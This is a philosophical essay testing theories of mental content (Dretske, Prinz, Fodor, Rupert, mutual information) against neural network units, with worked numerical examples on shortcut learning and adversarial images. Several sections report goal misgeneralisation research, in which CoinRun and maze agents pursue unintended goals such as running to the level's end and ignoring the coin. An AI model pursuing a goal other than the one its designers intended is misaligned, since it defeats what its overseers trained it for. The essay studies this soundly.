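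The circle that Cummins found in the optimal-conditions clause also arises for networks, even if we don't treat their weights as representations. Much of what a network has learned about the world lies in its weights, so the optimal conditions could be those in which its built-in assumptions hold, just as the human visual system works well where corners are square. But in *Mental Representation and Meaning*, Cummins observes that people constantly build artificial systems whose design embodies false assumptions. The network that told wolves from huskies by the snow is one. In a world that fits its assumption, snow appears with wolves and never with huskies, so its state covaries with both snow and wolves. If we vary the background freely, the state covaries with snow alone. We can call the snow a misleading cue only if we already take the state to be about wolves.

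## Can the training period fix what a state represents?

Perhaps the state that occurs with snow is about wolves because of how it arose. Training adjusted the network's weights when it confused wolves with huskies, so the state's content could depend on that history rather than on current test conditions. Dretske proposed a theory of this kind in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A child learning what a bird is sees birds and other things, and a teacher corrects her until one of her internal states occurs for birds and not for the rest. What the state indicates during this learning period becomes its content. If an aeroplane later triggers the state, she misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

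The proposal deals with many unwanted causes at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a teacher trains an organism, in good light and without distractions, to tell real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and questions. After training, the state is false whenever one of these other things, a drug or an electrode triggers it. The example unit confused foxes with dogs only in dim light. If engineers had trained the network only on well-lit photographs with no rugs, the unit's content would be "dog" and its later responses to foxes at dusk would be errors.

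### Prinz and the first cause

The philosopher Jesse Prinz combined Dretske's idea with a requirement of covariation. On his account, as described in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga, 2012), a concept means X if it meets two conditions. Other things being equal, Xs cause it in all nearby possible worlds where the person has the concept, and an X was its "incipient cause", the thing that first gave rise to it. Prinz added the second condition because look-alikes can meet the first. Water and its imaginary double XYZ might both cause someone's concept of water, but only water gave rise to it. Similarly, a concept that began with a dog would not cover foxes.

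Artiga objects that Prinz gives no reason why the first cause should matter so much. Suppose a caiman gave rise to one of John's concepts, which he has applied to crocodiles ever since. On Prinz's theory, John has misapplied it every time. Prinz can answer that the crocodiles gave rise to a new concept. But if the first crocodile did so, any new kind of cause would start a new concept, and nobody would ever misapply one. If a later crocodile did so, the meaning changed suddenly at that encounter, whereas meanings seem to change gradually.

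The condition is even harder to apply to a network. Before training, a unit's weights are random. If they are as likely to be negative as positive, any given image has an even chance of making the weighted sum positive, so the first photograph to activate the example unit may have shown a teapot. A defender of the condition could start counting when the unit began to respond mainly to dogs, but we could identify that moment only if we already knew that dogs were the causes that mattered.

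### When does learning stop?

In 1984, Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from having learned. Children use a new word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on a correct use, if they ever do. Cummins, in the chapter after *Covariance II*, adds that organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. This is a problem for Dretske, who needs the state to be a perfect indicator during the learning period. One could stipulate that a period counts as learning only if it produces a perfect indicator, but then there may never have been a learning period.

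The objection about the end of learning is much weaker for networks. Engineers stop training at a recorded step and save the weights, and in principle they can list every input the network received up to then. We can therefore say clearly where learning ends without using semantic terms.

The difficulty partly returns when training resumes. Engineers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller collections of dialogues or tasks. Suppose a wildlife charity fine-tunes our classifier for 1,000 steps on photographs in which dogs and foxes share the label "canine". The unit's response to a fox may have been an error before fine-tuning and may be correct afterwards. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so we can't point to an obvious step at which the content changed, just as we couldn't point to an obvious crocodile in John's case. We can still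 use the records to tell which inputs belong to which stage. But if a system keeps learning while people use it, there is no last step to record.

Cummins's point about perfection applies fully to networks. If the example unit already fired for some foxes during training, it was never a perfect indicator of dogs. Its early responses were worse, since they came from nearly random weights. A defender of the training-period view would have to consider only the end of training and explain why the remaining mistakes don't count.

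### A fox on the last day of training

In his other objection, Fodor grants that learning has an end. Suppose a student has learned to use a state for dogs, and immediately after the training she sees a fox, which triggers the state. We would like to say that she has mistaken the fox for a dog. But the same fox would also have triggered the state if she had seen it just before the training ended. So we could just as well say that she learned a state for "fox or dog", and that the state is now correct.

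This objection is strongest for a network, because engineers deploy the weights from the last training step. If a photograph of a fox makes the unit fire the day after training, it would normally have made the unit fire at the end of training, and anyone with the saved weights can check this. So anything that causes the state later would also have caused it in training. If these possible causes count toward what the state represents, the unit can never be wrong.

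A defender might reply that the teacher would have corrected the student. According to the encyclopedia, this reply may rely on what the teacher meant the student to learn, and a naturalistic theory can't use the teacher's intentions. The reply looks better for a network, where a program makes the corrections by comparing the output with a label in a file. But the labels still depend on what people mean by them, and the correction might have changed only units later than the one in question.

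The defender could instead count only the inputs that actually appeared in training. If no foxes appeared, the content would not include foxes. Dretske can't easily accept this restriction, because he defines information by laws, which also cover what would have happened with other inputs. A different theorist could accept it, but would then have to show that the actual inputs alone determine a definite content.

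### Cows and pastures

Even a complete record of training can't distinguish between two properties that were always present together. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on an easy cue that accompanied the intended property in training but doesn't always accompany it elsewhere. In an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), recognition programs found and classified cows correctly in common settings such as Alpine pastures, but missed or misclassified them on beaches.

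To study the problem under more controlled conditions, the paper introduced a collection of images from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture automatically when something triggers them. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view, so researchers can test whether a program still recognises an animal in front of a new background. Overall, the paper found that recognition programs generalised poorly to new environments.

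Research on this problem continues. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model intended to represent wildlife the same way across regions. The paper uses the Terra Incognita images, which cover 16 classes from the south-western United States, and images of 46 classes from the African savanna. It also lists other difficulties in the American images, including poor light at night, motion blur, plants in front of the animals and animals very close to the camera. Some of these probably vary between cameras, so a failure at a new place doesn't by itself prove that the program relied on the background.

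Training can fail to separate an animal from its background, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a unit receives a signal c from earlier units that respond to cows and a signal p from earlier units that respond to pasture. Each signal is 1 when the thing is present and 0 otherwise. The unit fires when w₁c + w₂p is greater than 1. In the training images, cows and pasture always appear together. The following pairs of weights then give the same result for every training image, including those with neither.

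| Weight for cow | Weight for pasture | Cow on a pasture | Cow on a beach | Empty pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the simplest method, each training step changes a weight in proportion to both the error and the signal it multiplies. The two signals are equal in every training image, so both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1 and training raises their sum to 1.2, they end at 0.7 and 0.5, and the unit doesn't fire for a cow on a beach.

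The easier cue can also gain an advantage. Suppose the pasture produces a signal of 2, twice as strong as the cow's, because it fills more of the picture. Its weight then grows twice as fast as the cow's and multiplies a signal twice as strong. If both weights start at zero, the pasture contributes four fifths of the sum, even though it was no more reliable than the cow.

The training record is equally consistent with the state representing "cow", "pasture" or "cow on a pasture". Prinz's condition doesn't help to choose between them, because the first cow and the first pasture appeared together.

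Dretske answered a similar problem. Every sample of water that a child sees contains oxygen atoms, but she doesn't thereby learn the concept of oxygen. Her concept depends on which properties cause her response, and we can test this by showing her rust or air, which also contain oxygen atoms. Similarly, we could paste a cow into an image of a beach and see whether the unit fires, which would distinguish the first row of the table from the others. But these tests use examples that weren't part of the training. If the response to a new image can help to fix content, we need a reason to exclude the response to a new fox.

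We could try to avoid relying on new images by examining how the unit calculated its response to the training images. In the second row of the table, for example, the whole sum comes from the pasture. This method separates cows from pastures. But if we applied it to the dog unit, we would probably find that the response came from signals for fur, muzzles and pointed ears. A fox has all of these, so the unit's content would be the look of a dog, and its response to the fox would be correct.

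### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. An agent is a program that chooses actions, here using a network, and reinforcement learning trains it to choose actions that lead to reward. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the only reward is for getting a coin at the far right, beyond several obstacles. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. So during training, reaching the coin always coincides with reaching the far right of the level.

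Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but appears to pursue an unintended goal.

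An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. A later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how often this can happen. After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Their trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

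The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward as a single number, gives more direct evidence of what an agent's internal states represent than the agent's behaviour does. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A high estimate at the end of a level with no coin there is mistaken if it represents a nearby coin, but correct if it represents the end wall. In training, the coin and the wall were always together.

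The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, kept moving the character right, and the character passed through the wall in all 114 cases. Both parts had learned from the same levels, but the critic responded to the wall and the actor's behaviour fitted "move right". A defender could reply that training adjusts the two parts by different calculations, so each has its own history. In that case the levels alone don't fix content, and the defender also has to explain how the details of the calculations contribute.

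Another of their experiments removed the link with position by placing a yellow diagonal line at random in a maze. They rewarded an agent for reaching the line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The colour and the shape had always occurred together in training, so the record gave no reason to treat one rather than the other as the agent's goal.

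### Does more varied training help?

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the coin is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The training levels don't have to cover every position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also coped with coins anywhere else.

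More recent work suggests that the necessary share varies considerably between environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to place the cheese away from the dish in about 1 per cent of levels.

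They also proved that rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If no more than 1 per cent of the levels separate the cheese from the corner, an agent that scores 0 on those levels can still meet this standard. The record then contains evidence that distinguishes the two goals, but the agent may still pursue the wrong one. If the agent has a state that always occurs at the corner, with or without cheese, Dretske's definition would assign that state the content "corner", since the probability of cheese given that state is below 1.

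Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that don't require the trainers to know in advance which levels matter. A second program selects levels with high regret, meaning the agent's score falls far short of the best possible. A level where the mouse runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the program shows it more levels of that kind. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, largely prevented the failure in all three environments, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels separated the goals. Versions that estimated the best score were less reliable, and in a game with keys and chests one of them did worse than ordinary training.

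More varied training succeeds when the two candidate contents occur separately often enough to change the weights, and when the labels or rewards are right in those cases. The state may then stop responding to the unwanted property altogether, which improves the network itself as well as its training record. But the program that selects training levels can use only the levels it can reach. If none of the original levels separated the cheese from the corner, the method worked only when the program could edit levels to separate them. A program that moves cheese around a maze will never produce a plastic cheese that brings no reward unless somebody included one among the objects it can place.

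If the training record fixes a unit's content, that content depends on which alternatives the trainers included. Suppose two teams train units that fire for exactly the same images, none of which show foxes. One team's training images included foxes, which rules out "dog or fox" as the content of its unit. The other team didn't think to include foxes, so "dog or fox" fits its record as well as "dog" does. On this view, only the first unit has the definite content "dog". A defender of a historical theory may accept that units that work alike can differ in content because their histories differ. It is harder to accept that the second unit lacks a definite content because its training images left out foxes, which it wouldn't respond to anyway.

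The defender can add that the trainers' intentions need not appear in the theory. A breeder's intentions explain why a dachshund has short legs, but we can measure the legs without mentioning the breeder. A list of training files is likewise a physical fact, whatever led people to choose them. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is circular, but it means that the theory leaves content undetermined wherever the list does. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to go for the coin, but their training levels fit "coin" and "end of the level" equally well. To choose "coin", we would have to appeal to something besides those levels, such as what the designers wanted.

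## Does it help that some causes depend on others?

Fodor's own solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is based on how the causes of a state depend on one another, rather than on good conditions or a learning period. A fox can trigger someone's dog state because it looks like a dog. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop too. But if the person learned to tell the animals apart, foxes would stop triggering it while dogs still did. The link from foxes depends on the link from dogs but not the reverse, so Fodor calls the dependence asymmetric and concludes that the state means "dog".

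### Three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory roughly as follows. R means "dog" if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause R;
2. whenever things other than dogs actually cause R, their doing so depends asymmetrically on dogs causing R;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from dogs would at once break the others.

The laws can have exceptions. *A Theory of Reference*, a critical discussion of Fodor, compares them with generalisations in geology, which hold when other things are equal.

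The third condition excludes dependence that is merely historical. A dog that salivates at food can learn to salivate at a bell. The bell probably has this effect only because the food had it first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Similarly, someone might learn to use a state for dogs by watching only foxes, and we wouldn't want that to make the state mean "fox". According to *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning*, some dependences of the kind Fodor describes are still irrelevant to meaning.

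Fodor preferred this theory to optimal conditions because it lets a state have many causes even when nothing has gone wrong. Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content* that thinking about horses may lead someone to think about cows. The thought of a cow then has a cause that isn't a cow, although the person has made no mistake and may be in perfect health and good light. An optimal-conditions theory has to describe a situation in which only cows cause the thought. Fodor's theory allows the horse thought as a cause, provided that it causes cow thoughts only because cows do. It answers the question about Fido in the same way.

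Boghossian argues that Fodor needs such a situation after all. Suppose that in some possible situations only dogs and foxes trigger R, and in others only dogs and wolves do, but dogs are never the only trigger. Then we can't establish that the link from dogs is the basic one, because the basic cause could be a complex condition that combines dogs with one of the other animals. To rule this out, Fodor has to assume a possible situation in which only dogs trigger R. Fodor replied that optimal-conditions theorists take their situation to be possible under the laws of nature, whereas his own breaks one. Boghossian grants the difference but thinks his other objections apply either way.

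### Mice and shrews

Cummins doubts that the dependence is asymmetric. In *Covariance II*, he considers someone whose mouse state is also triggered by shrews, because both animals have a mousey look. Fodor's theory requires the first of these statements to be true and the second to be false:

(1) If mice didn't cause the mouse state, shrews wouldn't either.

(2) If shrews didn't cause the mouse state, mice wouldn't either.

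Each animal causes the look, and the look causes the state, so the links can break in three places.

| Where the chain breaks | Do mice still cause the state? | Do shrews still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Between the mousey look and the state | No | No |
| Between shrews and the mousey look | Yes | No |
| Between mice and the mousey look | No | Yes |

Statement (2) is false, as required, if the person learns to distinguish shrews from mice and shrews no longer look mousey to her. By the same rule, we evaluate (1) by supposing that mice stop looking mousey, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease. But shrews would still look mousey and cause the state, so (1) would be false too. To make (1) true, we have to suppose that the mousey look no longer causes the state, but the same supposition makes (2) true as well. Fodor therefore gets the truth values he needs only if we evaluate the two statements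 by different rules.

Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to someone who accepts two rules and a messier definition, but he complains that the result no longer explains anything. It is hard to believe that a state means "mouse" *because* of both what would happen if looks lost their effect and what would happen if shrews looked different.

A defender could say that we should always imagine the smallest change that makes the "if" clause true, which may well occur at different places in the chain for different clauses. This is generally a reasonable way to treat such statements, but it doesn't clearly give the right result here. Learning to recognise shrews may be a smaller change than cutting the mousey look off from the state. But a disease that disfigures mice also seems smaller than cutting that link, and it would make (1) false. Cummins adds that learning about shrews might only make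 people unsure about both animals, in which case anything that broke one link would break the other.

*A Theory of Reference* raises a similar doubt about the word "soldier", which both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause us to use. If pretenders stopped causing us to use the word, the most likely reason would be that its meaning had changed, in which case real soldiers would stop causing us to use it too. It is a much more remote possibility that people had become able to spot every pretender.

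In another of Cummins's examples, the children of a tribe learn to catch mice, which the tribe needs for a potion. Mice are so rare that a girl called Broomhilda practises on shrews and has never seen a mouse. She wouldn't have a state that shrews trigger if the tribe didn't need mice, and mice wouldn't trigger it if she hadn't practised on shrews. Each link depends on the other, but Cummins thinks the state means "mouse", because Broomhilda knows that only mice work in the potion. Fodor answers with the third condition, under which only her present dispositions count. Cummins finds this ad hoc, although Fodor has a separate reason for it in the example of the salivating dog.

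### Things that nobody can tell apart

The asymmetry disappears if two kinds of thing are indistinguishable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade before chemists could tell them apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing a thought of jade then would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. So on Fodor's theory, the thought can mean neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite". It can't mean "jade" either, since breaking the link from either mineral would break the link from jade.

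Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, whose differences from water appear only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where nobody could survive to measure them. In every situation people can reach, ABC would cause thoughts of water if water did. Yet these thoughts seem to be about water only. Fodor tried to exclude such cases by also requiring that whatever a state represents has actually caused that state at some time. If all the ABC is on Pluto, it fails this requirement because it has never caused anybody to think of water.

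Boghossian objects that the addition also excludes a simple concept of unicorns, since no unicorn has ever caused a thought. The addition fails even for water if our lakes contain traces of ABC, because ABC would then sometimes have caused thoughts of water. We would regard the traces as an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold, but Fodor's theory would include them in the content.

The same problem arises in a network if a dimly lit fox and a dimly lit dog produce the same activations throughout a layer. Fodor's additional condition doesn't exclude foxes if a fox has already made the unit fire.

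### Does the dependence presuppose meaning?

Several critics have asked why the dependence should exist at all. The state R is a physical event in a brain, and many things ought to be able to cause it whether or not dogs do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the charge, the tempting explanation is circular. It says that foxes trigger R only because dogs do, since R means "dog" and we associate foxes with dogs. This uses the meaning to explain the dependence, whereas Fodor wanted the dependence to explain the meaning. *A Theory of Reference* makes the same objection by asking what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat". We could answer if told to imagine that the word referred to something else, but Fodor can't tell us this, because reference is what he is trying to explain.

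Networks make part of this charge easier to answer. Foxes make the example unit fire because they activate many of the same earlier units as dogs, and we can trace the connections without saying what any unit means. However, tracing them reveals a shared route, which resembles the mousey look. This explains why the two links tend to break together, but not why the link from dogs should be the basic one.

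### Electrodes and overwritten activations

Adams and Aizawa (1992), in *“X” means X*, argue that Fodor's conditions are both too strong and too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case from their later work that suggests the conditions are too strong. A microelectrode or a drug could presumably produce almost any brain event, whatever its usual causes. If an electrode can cause R independently of the link between dogs and R, the second condition fails. The same is true of nearly every state, so hardly any state would get its content in the way Fodor describes.

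Interventions on a network raise the same difficulty. If a researcher overwrites a unit's activation with a number above the threshold, the unit fires, and would do so even if all its incoming weights were zero and no dog could affect it. A defender might point out that the second condition mentions only actual causes, so a unit nobody has overwritten still meets it. But then the unit would lose its content the first time a researcher overwrote its activation, which is hard to accept.

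It would be better to count only causes that act through the network's input. For an image classifier, this restriction is easy to state without semantic terms and seems less arbitrary than a list of forbidden instruments, because everything the classifier receives from the world arrives as pixels. The restriction is less suitable for people, whose thoughts often follow from other thoughts. It also does not exclude adversarial images, since an attacker can change the pixels without altering the network itself.

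### Retraining the example unit

Fodor's test cases require us to imagine breaking a law of nature, but a network's links depend on weights that an engineer can change. This suggests a test that Fodor did not propose. An engineer could retrain the example unit until foxes no longer make it fire, then check whether dogs still do. The engineer could then go back to the original weights, retrain the unit until dogs no longer make it fire, and check whether foxes still do. On Fodor's theory, the unit represents dogs if dogs still make it fire after the first retraining but foxes don't after the second.

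The result depends on how we change the weights. Suppose the unit receives three signals from earlier units: one for a look that dogs and dim foxes share, one for floppy ears, which only the dogs have, and one for a bushy tail, which only the foxes have. Each signal is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.2 for the shared look and 0 for the ears and the tail, and the unit fires when the weighted sum exceeds 1.

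| Change | Sum for a dog | Sum for a fox | Links that break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | Neither |
| Weight for the shared look falls to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both |
| Weight for the tail falls to −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Fox only |
| Weight for the ears falls to −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Dog only |

All three changes are the same size, and no smaller change to a single weight breaks either link. If we lower the weight for the tail to remove foxes and the weight for the shared look to remove dogs, we get the asymmetry Fodor needs. But we have again used a different rule for each.

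Other ways of measuring the size of a change don't help in this case. If we may change only connections already in use, we have to lower the weight for the shared look, and each link depends on the other. We could also measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The smallest change that stops foxes from making the unit fire then lowers the weights for the shared look and the tail by 0.1 each. This leaves the sum for a dog at 1.1, so dogs still make the unit fire. The smallest change that stops dogs lowers the weights for the shared look and the ears by 0.1 each, and foxes still make the unit fire, so neither link depends on the other.

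We do get an asymmetry if dogs activate the unit more strongly than foxes. Suppose the weight for the ears is 0.6, so that the sum is 1.8 for a dog and 1.2 for a fox. On the measure with squares, the smallest change that removes foxes leaves the sum for a dog at 1.7. To remove dogs, we have to lower the weights for the shared look and the ears by 0.4 each, and the sum for a fox then falls to 0.8. Foxes now depend on dogs but not the reverse, so the test gives the content "dog".

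The same reasoning can pick out the wrong cause. Suppose a different unit responds only to fur, with a weight of 1.2. A rug filling the picture produces a fur signal of 2 and a dog produces a signal of 1, so the sums are 2.4 for the rug and 1.2 for the dog. If the weight falls to 1.0, rugs still make the unit fire but dogs do not. If it falls to 0.5, neither makes it fire. The link from dogs therefore depends asymmetrically on the link from rugs, so by this test the unit represents rugs. The test has the same fault as the proposal that a unit represents whatever activates it most strongly.

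*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes a more general argument against Fodor's laws, which is that the mechanism connecting the supposed content to the state usually has a part that the state's other causes don't share. Removing that part would break the content's link to the state but leave the other links intact. In the floppy ears example, a negative weight for the ears stops dogs, but not foxes, from causing the state.

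The training method may not tell us which change is smallest, because its result depends on the scale of the signals and on the photographs used. In the simplest method, each weight changes in proportion to its signal, so training on fox photographs lowers the weights for the shared look and the tail equally, as the measure with squares does. If an engineer made the tail signal ten times as strong, the unit would respond to every photograph as before, because the weight for the tail is 0. But retraining would then change mostly that weight and hardly affect the response to dogs. An engineer who wants to keep the response to dogs will also include dogs in the retraining, so if the unit still fires for dogs afterwards, that may only be because she trained it to.

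Studies that remove knowledge or concepts from networks give some idea of how far such damage spreads. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li and colleagues made language models forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. General test scores hardly changed, but scores in the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security fell. This fits the idea that related responses share parts of a mechanism, though it doesn't show which response is basic. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prevented any linear probe from detecting a concept by making the smallest possible change to the activations. The same change is smallest on a broad class of measures, so the choice of measure is not always a problem. But the method changes activations, not weights, and the result is about what a linear probe can detect, not which inputs trigger a unit.

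### Classifiers trained on invisible patterns

Adversarial images raise the same question about dependence. If noise added to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it "gibbon", does the noise produce that label only because gibbons do, or does it produce the label independently?

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns in such noise carry useful information. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of object, and changed each one slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to another class. They labeled it with that class, so an image that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". They then trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

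When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, accuracy on ordinary photographs was about 63 per cent, compared with 95 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. When they replaced each class with one fixed alternative, so that the visible object was consistently paired with the wrong label, accuracy was still about 44 per cent. So the faint patterns must also accompany the right objects in ordinary photographs.

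Later work qualified this result. Goh (2019) found that traces of features that withstand small changes to an image could explain some of the success with random classes but little of the success with fixed alternatives. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images that fooled a classifier, but new classifiers trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So only some adversarial noise contains patterns that correlate with real objects.

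Fodor's theory may treat these cases differently, though this is an inference from the theory and assumes that we break links by removing whole routes. Suppose an ordinary classifier recognises gibbons by both their shape and a faint pattern, and either is enough to produce the label "gibbon". If we remove the response to the pattern, the noise no longer produces the label, but gibbons still do because of their shape. To stop gibbons from producing the label, we have to remove both responses, which also stops the noise from producing it. The noise's effect therefore depends asymmetrically on that of gibbons, so on this theory the classifier has made a mistake about the panda, as most people would expect.

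The dependence is reversed for a classifier that learned only from the faint patterns. A real cat affects it through the pattern, so removing the response to the pattern also removes the response to cats. But if we filtered the pattern out of cat photographs, the classifier would stop responding to cats and still respond to the pattern. Its "cat" state would then represent the pattern, which is also closer to the state in the causal chain than the cat is. Nakkiran's kind of noise may be an independent cause, like an overwritten activation, if it reaches the state by a route that ordinary objects don't use.

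Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that we also need to know what the useful patterns are. They might be real features of objects that people can't see, or they might be artefacts of the way networks process images. Predictive success alone doesn't tell us which they are, because artefacts can be informative too. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps us work out where the sun was, even though it isn't an object in the scene. If the pattern on the panda is an artefact, there may be no texture of gibbon fur for the state to be correct about. Fodor's conditions don't distinguish these cases, since the links could depend on one another in the same way in both.

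## Can the strongest statistical dependence pick out one content?

Some theorists identify a state's content with whichever of its causes matches it best, without appealing to ideal conditions, training periods or dependences between laws. The match doesn't have to be perfect, so the state can sometimes misrepresent. If dogs match the example unit better than anything else, the unit represents dogs, and its responses to the 30 foxes are mistakes.

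Which content best matches a unit's firing depends on how we measure the match. Dretske's definition uses only the probability that a dog is present when the unit fires, and by that measure "dog or fox" always scores at least as high as "dog". Later theorists also count the cases where a dog is present but the unit doesn't fire.

### The cause that matches best

Eliasmith (2000) observes in *How Neurons Mean* that a mental state has far more causes than contents. Photons hitting the retina help to cause a thought of a dog, and so do the dog's ancestors. On his theory, a state represents whatever has the highest statistical dependence with it "under all stimulus conditions", provided the two are also causally related. Two events are statistically dependent if the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. A fox seen at dusk therefore counts as evidence about content just as a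 dog seen at noon does, and the theory doesn't have to specify which conditions are optimal.

The philosophers Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián summarize Marius Usher's 2001 theory as two conditions. A state represents dogs if dogs make that state more probable than anything else does, and if that state makes dogs more probable than any other state does. The second condition compares the state with other states. For example, a state that responds to all mammals may respond to every dog, but it is weaker evidence of a dog than a state that responds mostly to dogs.

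Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) uses only the first kind of comparison and applies only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. On this theory, a simple mental term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it, unless the thinker has fixed its reference by intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a creature's encounters with three kinds. Members of the first kind trigger a certain state 4 times out of 6, members of the second 3 times out of 3, and members of the third once out of 4. The state refers to the second kind because its members trigger the state at the highest rate, even though members of the first kind trigger it more often in total.

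Rupert's theory rules out several unwanted causes without describing good conditions. It rules out "dog or distant fox on a dark night" because that is not a natural kind. Electrodes rarely matter because the theory counts only what has actually happened to the thinker, and most people never have electrodes in their brains. Questions are harder to exclude. The encyclopedia suggests that "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think of pigs more reliably than real pigs do. If so, the theory implies that her pig state refers to the question.

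### What a firing rate favours

The example unit fires for 90 per cent of dogs, 30 per cent of foxes, and 70 per cent of dogs and foxes together. Rupert's measure therefore gives the intended content, "dog". More generally, a disjunction can't score higher than its highest-scoring part, because the firing rate for a combined group is an average of the rates for its parts.

For the same reason, we can often raise the rate by choosing a smaller part. Suppose 100 of the 200 dogs face the camera and all 100 make the unit fire. The firing rate is then 1.00 for "dog seen from the front" but only 0.90 for "dog", so the measure favours the narrower content. Rupert can reply that dogs seen from the front are not a natural kind. But as Artiga and Sebastián point out, he counts as natural any kind that scientists find useful without mentioning meanings. Geneticists study breeds, so if every poodle makes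 the unit fire, his theory may imply that the unit represents poodles.

Rupert's reliance on actual encounters causes a different problem. A copy of the classifier installed in a park might receive 100 photographs of dogs and one of a wolf, and its unit might fire for 90 of the dogs and for the wolf. This copy's unit would then represent wolves, because it fired for 100% of the wolf photographs and only 90% of the dog photographs. Requiring a minimum number of encounters would help, but Rupert would then need a reason for choosing that number.

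Lighting also affects the result, although the theory includes no special conditions. In dim light, the unit fired for a larger share of the foxes than of the dogs. If nine in ten photographs of each animal were dim, the unit would fire for 64 per cent of the dogs and about 68 per cent of the foxes. On Rupert's measure, the unit would therefore represent foxes if the network mostly received images from night cameras, even if its weights were unchanged.

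### Mutual information

A narrow content such as "dog seen from the front" has a high firing rate because the rate ignores what happens when no such dog is present. Mutual information takes account of all the combinations: dog and firing, dog and no firing, firing without a dog, and neither. It measures how much, on average, we learn about whether there is a dog by finding out whether the unit fired. The unit of measurement is the bit, the amount we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. In symbols,

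I(X; R) = Σ P(x, r) log₂ [P(x, r) / (P(x)P(r))],

where x is "dog" or "no dog", r is "fires" or "doesn't fire", and the sum runs over all four combinations. P(x, r) is the probability that x and r occur together. If the unit fired independently of dogs, P(x, r) would equal P(x)P(r), every logarithm would be 0, and the mutual information would be 0.

Among the 1,000 images, a dog is present and the unit fires in 180, so P(x, r) is 0.18. The probability of a dog is 0.2 and that of firing is 0.224, so the first term is 0.18 × log₂(0.18/0.0448), or 0.361. The four terms together give

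0.361 − 0.059 − 0.089 + 0.215 = 0.428 bits.

The same calculation gives 0.40 bits for "dog or fox" and 0.25 for "dog seen from the front". Mutual information is therefore higher for "dog" than for either the wider or the narrower content, and the calculation doesn't rely on natural kinds or good light.

Now suppose the collection contains 50 dogs, 250 foxes and the same 700 other images. The unit still fires for 90 per cent of the dogs, 30 per cent of the foxes and 2 per cent of the rest.

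| Measure | "Dog", 200 dogs and 100 foxes | "Dog or fox", 200 dogs and 100 foxes | "Dog", 50 dogs and 250 foxes | "Dog or fox", 50 dogs and 250 foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of firing given the content | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the content given firing | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

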